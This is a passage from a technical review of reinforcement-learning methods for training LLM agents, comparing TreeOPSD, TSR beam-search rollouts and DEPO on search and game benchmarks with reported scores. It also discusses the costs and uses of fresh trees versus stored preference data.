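A DPO pair has no such stopping point, so more training keeps widening the gap between the two actions. Zou and colleagues show that if two siblings have equal and opposite values, their method starts in the same direction as a DPO pair and then stops when it reaches the targets. It can also raise both siblings when both are good, whereas a DPO pair has to treat one as the loser. This would help with the household agent that could fetch either of two clean pans.

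The target may have less effect than this argument implies. If the tokens in a turn already have an average probability of 0.9, their probability can rise by a factor of at most 1.11, so the policy can never reach a target of 1.36. The correction is also small when the policy has barely changed. If the turn's tokens become 1% more likely, the push falls from 0.96 to about 0.93. DPO can also have a stopping point if the developer uses the conservative version, which assumes some labels are wrong.

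### Results on deep research

Zou and colleagues tested TreeOPSD on the same four sets of multi-document questions that Tree-GRPO used and on deep research, where an agent may need dozens of searches to find an answer. They also trained a control called TreePO, which uses the same trees and values but keeps the push fixed at $V$. The table gives the average percentage of exact answers. GRPO used eight attempts per question, and the tree methods had the same expected compute.

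| Model | Method | Multi-document questions | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 43.37 | 12.18 |
| Qwen3-4B | TreePO | 43.40 | 13.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | TreeOPSD | 44.13 | 15.45 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO | 44.80 | 16.23 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | TreePO | 45.05 | 17.59 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | TreeOPSD | 45.93 | 21.20 |

With the larger model, TreeOPSD beat GRPO by 4.97 points on deep research. Branching accounted for 1.36 of those points and the targets for 3.61. The score rose from 10.36 to 17.47 on BrowseComp-Plus, which has a fixed collection of documents. On the three tests that use the open web, it rose from 4.50 to 6.40 on BrowseComp, from 31.07 to 34.95 on GAIA and from 19 to 26 on xbench-DeepSearch. GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch have only about 100 questions each, so their gains amount to four and seven questions.

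The result for the smaller model is more reliable because Zou and colleagues repeated its training five times. The standard deviation of the deep research scores was less than 0.4 points, and the three methods ranked in the same order every time. The targets helped only when combined with branching. With eight separate attempts and no branches, TreeOPSD scored 11.28, slightly less than GRPO.

On multi-document questions, branching alone added almost nothing with these newer models, although it had added five points in the Tree-GRPO experiments with Qwen2.5-3B. A weak baseline may explain part of the earlier gain. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO scored 26.7 in the Tree-GRPO paper and 31.73 in Zou and colleagues' tests, where it had twice as many attempts per question. TreeOPSD scored 35.58 with the Llama model in the latter tests.

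### Searching while collecting attempts

A search can also improve the attempts themselves before ordinary reinforcement learning uses them. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues tested this in *TSR* (February 2026). Their best version used beam search, with two partial attempts kept at a time. At each turn, the policy proposes four actions in total, the environment carries them out, and a scoring rule picks the two best results to continue from. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on the finished attempts, using the original task reward.

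Qwen2.5-3B was trained in three environments and tested without search. In Sokoban, where pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, the success rate rose from 43.7% to 52.3%. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice without falling into a hole, it rose from 48.7% to 60.7%. In a reduced version of WebShop, it rose from 70.3% to 85.3%, and the trained agent needed fewer turns.

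Beam search doubled the number of actions tried during training, but the extra computation doesn't explain the gain. In FrozenLake, twice as many ordinary attempts raised success only to 49.5%, and four times as many to 49.8%.

However, the scoring rules do provide extra information. In FrozenLake, the rule uses the agent's distance from the goal and the locations of the holes. In WebShop, it rewards milestones such as reaching a product page. Djuhera and colleagues report that search still helped when it used only the final reward, though it needed more rollouts.

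FrozenLake also shows how a search can reward luck. An action there works as intended only a third of the time, and the program scores where the agent ends up. A bad move followed by a lucky slide can therefore survive selection, and training then makes that move more likely. The overall gain suggests that good moves still survived more often.

Too much search made the agent worse. Success in FrozenLake was 61.3% with a beam of 5, but fell to 53.8% with 20 and to 45.1% with 30, which is below the result without search. Djuhera and colleagues attribute this to attempts that differ too much from what the policy would do by itself. GRPO limits how far such data can change the policy, so much of it has little effect.

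Unlike the tree methods, TSR usually discards the losing branches. The policy trains on better attempts but on fewer direct comparisons between a good action and a bad one, which makes TSR closer to Expert Iteration than to DPO.

### What fresh trees solve and what they don't

Fresh trees largely solve the problem of outdated data, because they contain the current policy's own mistakes and their outcomes reflect its current ability to finish the task. The policy can still drift in ways the comparisons don't control. Song, Swamy and colleagues proved that online methods need less coverage, but their proof relies on a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and neither TreeOPSD nor TSR uses one.

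Tree-GRPO, TreeOPSD and TSR take every action from the current policy, so they still miss actions that the policy never proposes. In TreeOPSD, if none of the 12 attempts at a task succeeds, all the values are zero and the agent learns nothing new from the tree.

A wrong success check does as much harm here as it does with stored pairs. In a test example from the Tree-GRPO paper, the agent had to name a cast member of the show with the character Michael Knight. It answered David Hasselhoff, who played Knight in the original *Knight Rider*. The reference answers were two actors from a later series, so the check marked his name wrong, and the paper presents this as a failure to explore further. If this happened in training, every branch with that answer would count as a failure.

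Training on fresh trees also gives developers less time to notice such errors, because the policy learns from the wrong labels before anyone looks at them. Developers can inspect a stored dataset, correct the check and relabel everything before training begins.

### Where stored preferences remain useful

Building new trees during training requires an environment that can run the whole time. With its default settings, Tree-GRPO scored more than half a million attempts to train one model. This is feasible with a local copy of Wikipedia, but not with a restaurant booking site. With stored preferences, the developer needs the environment only while collecting the data, and can then use the same data to train several models.

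Two systems from 2026 described earlier, Agentic-DPO and VeruSteer, also train on preference pairs without running the environment again.

Stored data also suits a developer who wants to change how an agent works rather than what it can do. *DEPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to use fewer steps and less text. It used stored data because this requires neither fresh attempts during training nor a separate reward model. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model than those being trained, ran MCTS in WebShop and in BabyAI, a grid world with commands such as "go to the red ball". Trajectories with a high reward and fewer than seven steps became good examples, and those with a slightly lower reward and more than seven steps became bad ones. GPT-4.1 mini then rewrote the reasoning, and the good examples had to use fewer tokens per step.

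DEPO trains on good and bad trajectories without pairing them. It extends KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each example, so the examples don't need to share a starting point. DEPO also gives a bonus to good trajectories that are short.

DeepSeek-V3 completed 11% of the WebShop tasks and 61% of the BabyAI tasks by itself. An 8-billion-parameter Llama agent trained on DeepSeek-V3's search results completed 50% and 88%. In BabyAI, this agent used 61% fewer tokens than after imitation alone, but plain KTO had already reduced token use by 59%. A Qwen agent gained more from DEPO. Its success rate in BabyAI rose from 58% with KTO to 75%, and its average number of steps fell from 22.8 to 16.7.

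It isn't clear that the bonus caused this improvement. The bonus is a fixed number for each trajectory, so it can only change how strongly training updates the model on that example. Under the published formula, it makes the first update on a five-step success less than 1% weaker. The labels probably account for most of the improvement, since they already separate short successes from longer, less successful attempts. A developer with stored trajectories could apply a different step limit without running the search again.
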